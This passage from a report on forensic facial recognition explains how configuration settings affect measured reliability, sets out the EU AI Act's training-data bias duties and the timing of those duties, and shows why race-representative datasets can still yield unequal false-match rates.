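How a laboratory configures a system also affects its results. At its default minimum face size, the commercial system found no usable face in 22% of Geradts's pictures, mainly surveillance images with small faces. With a lower minimum, this fell to 3.3%. A test at the default setting would have left out many of the hardest pictures and could have made the system look more reliable than it would be in casework.

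### What the law asks of training data

The European Union's AI Act treats remote biometric identification and AI that evaluates evidence in criminal investigations as high-risk. According to Geradts's summary of Article 10, developers of these systems must examine their training, validation and test data for possible bias and make the data as representative as possible. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

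Developers may find it hard to collect the photographs they need to comply, because European data protection law requires a specific legal basis for processing biometric data that identify people. A laboratory that wants to test its system on each ancestry group faces the same obstacle, which is one reason Geradts used artificial faces.

Representative data may not make error rates equal across racial groups. The population of England and Wales is about 82% white, 9% Asian and 4% Black, according to the census figures NPL uses. MS-Celeb-1M is about 76% Caucasian, 9% Asian or Indian and 15% African. By race alone, a dataset of mostly Western celebrities could therefore pass as roughly representative of such a country, even though models trained on such data make far more false matches for Black and Asian people. That disparity would have to be found under the duty to look for bias, because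 the test of representativeness would not reveal it.
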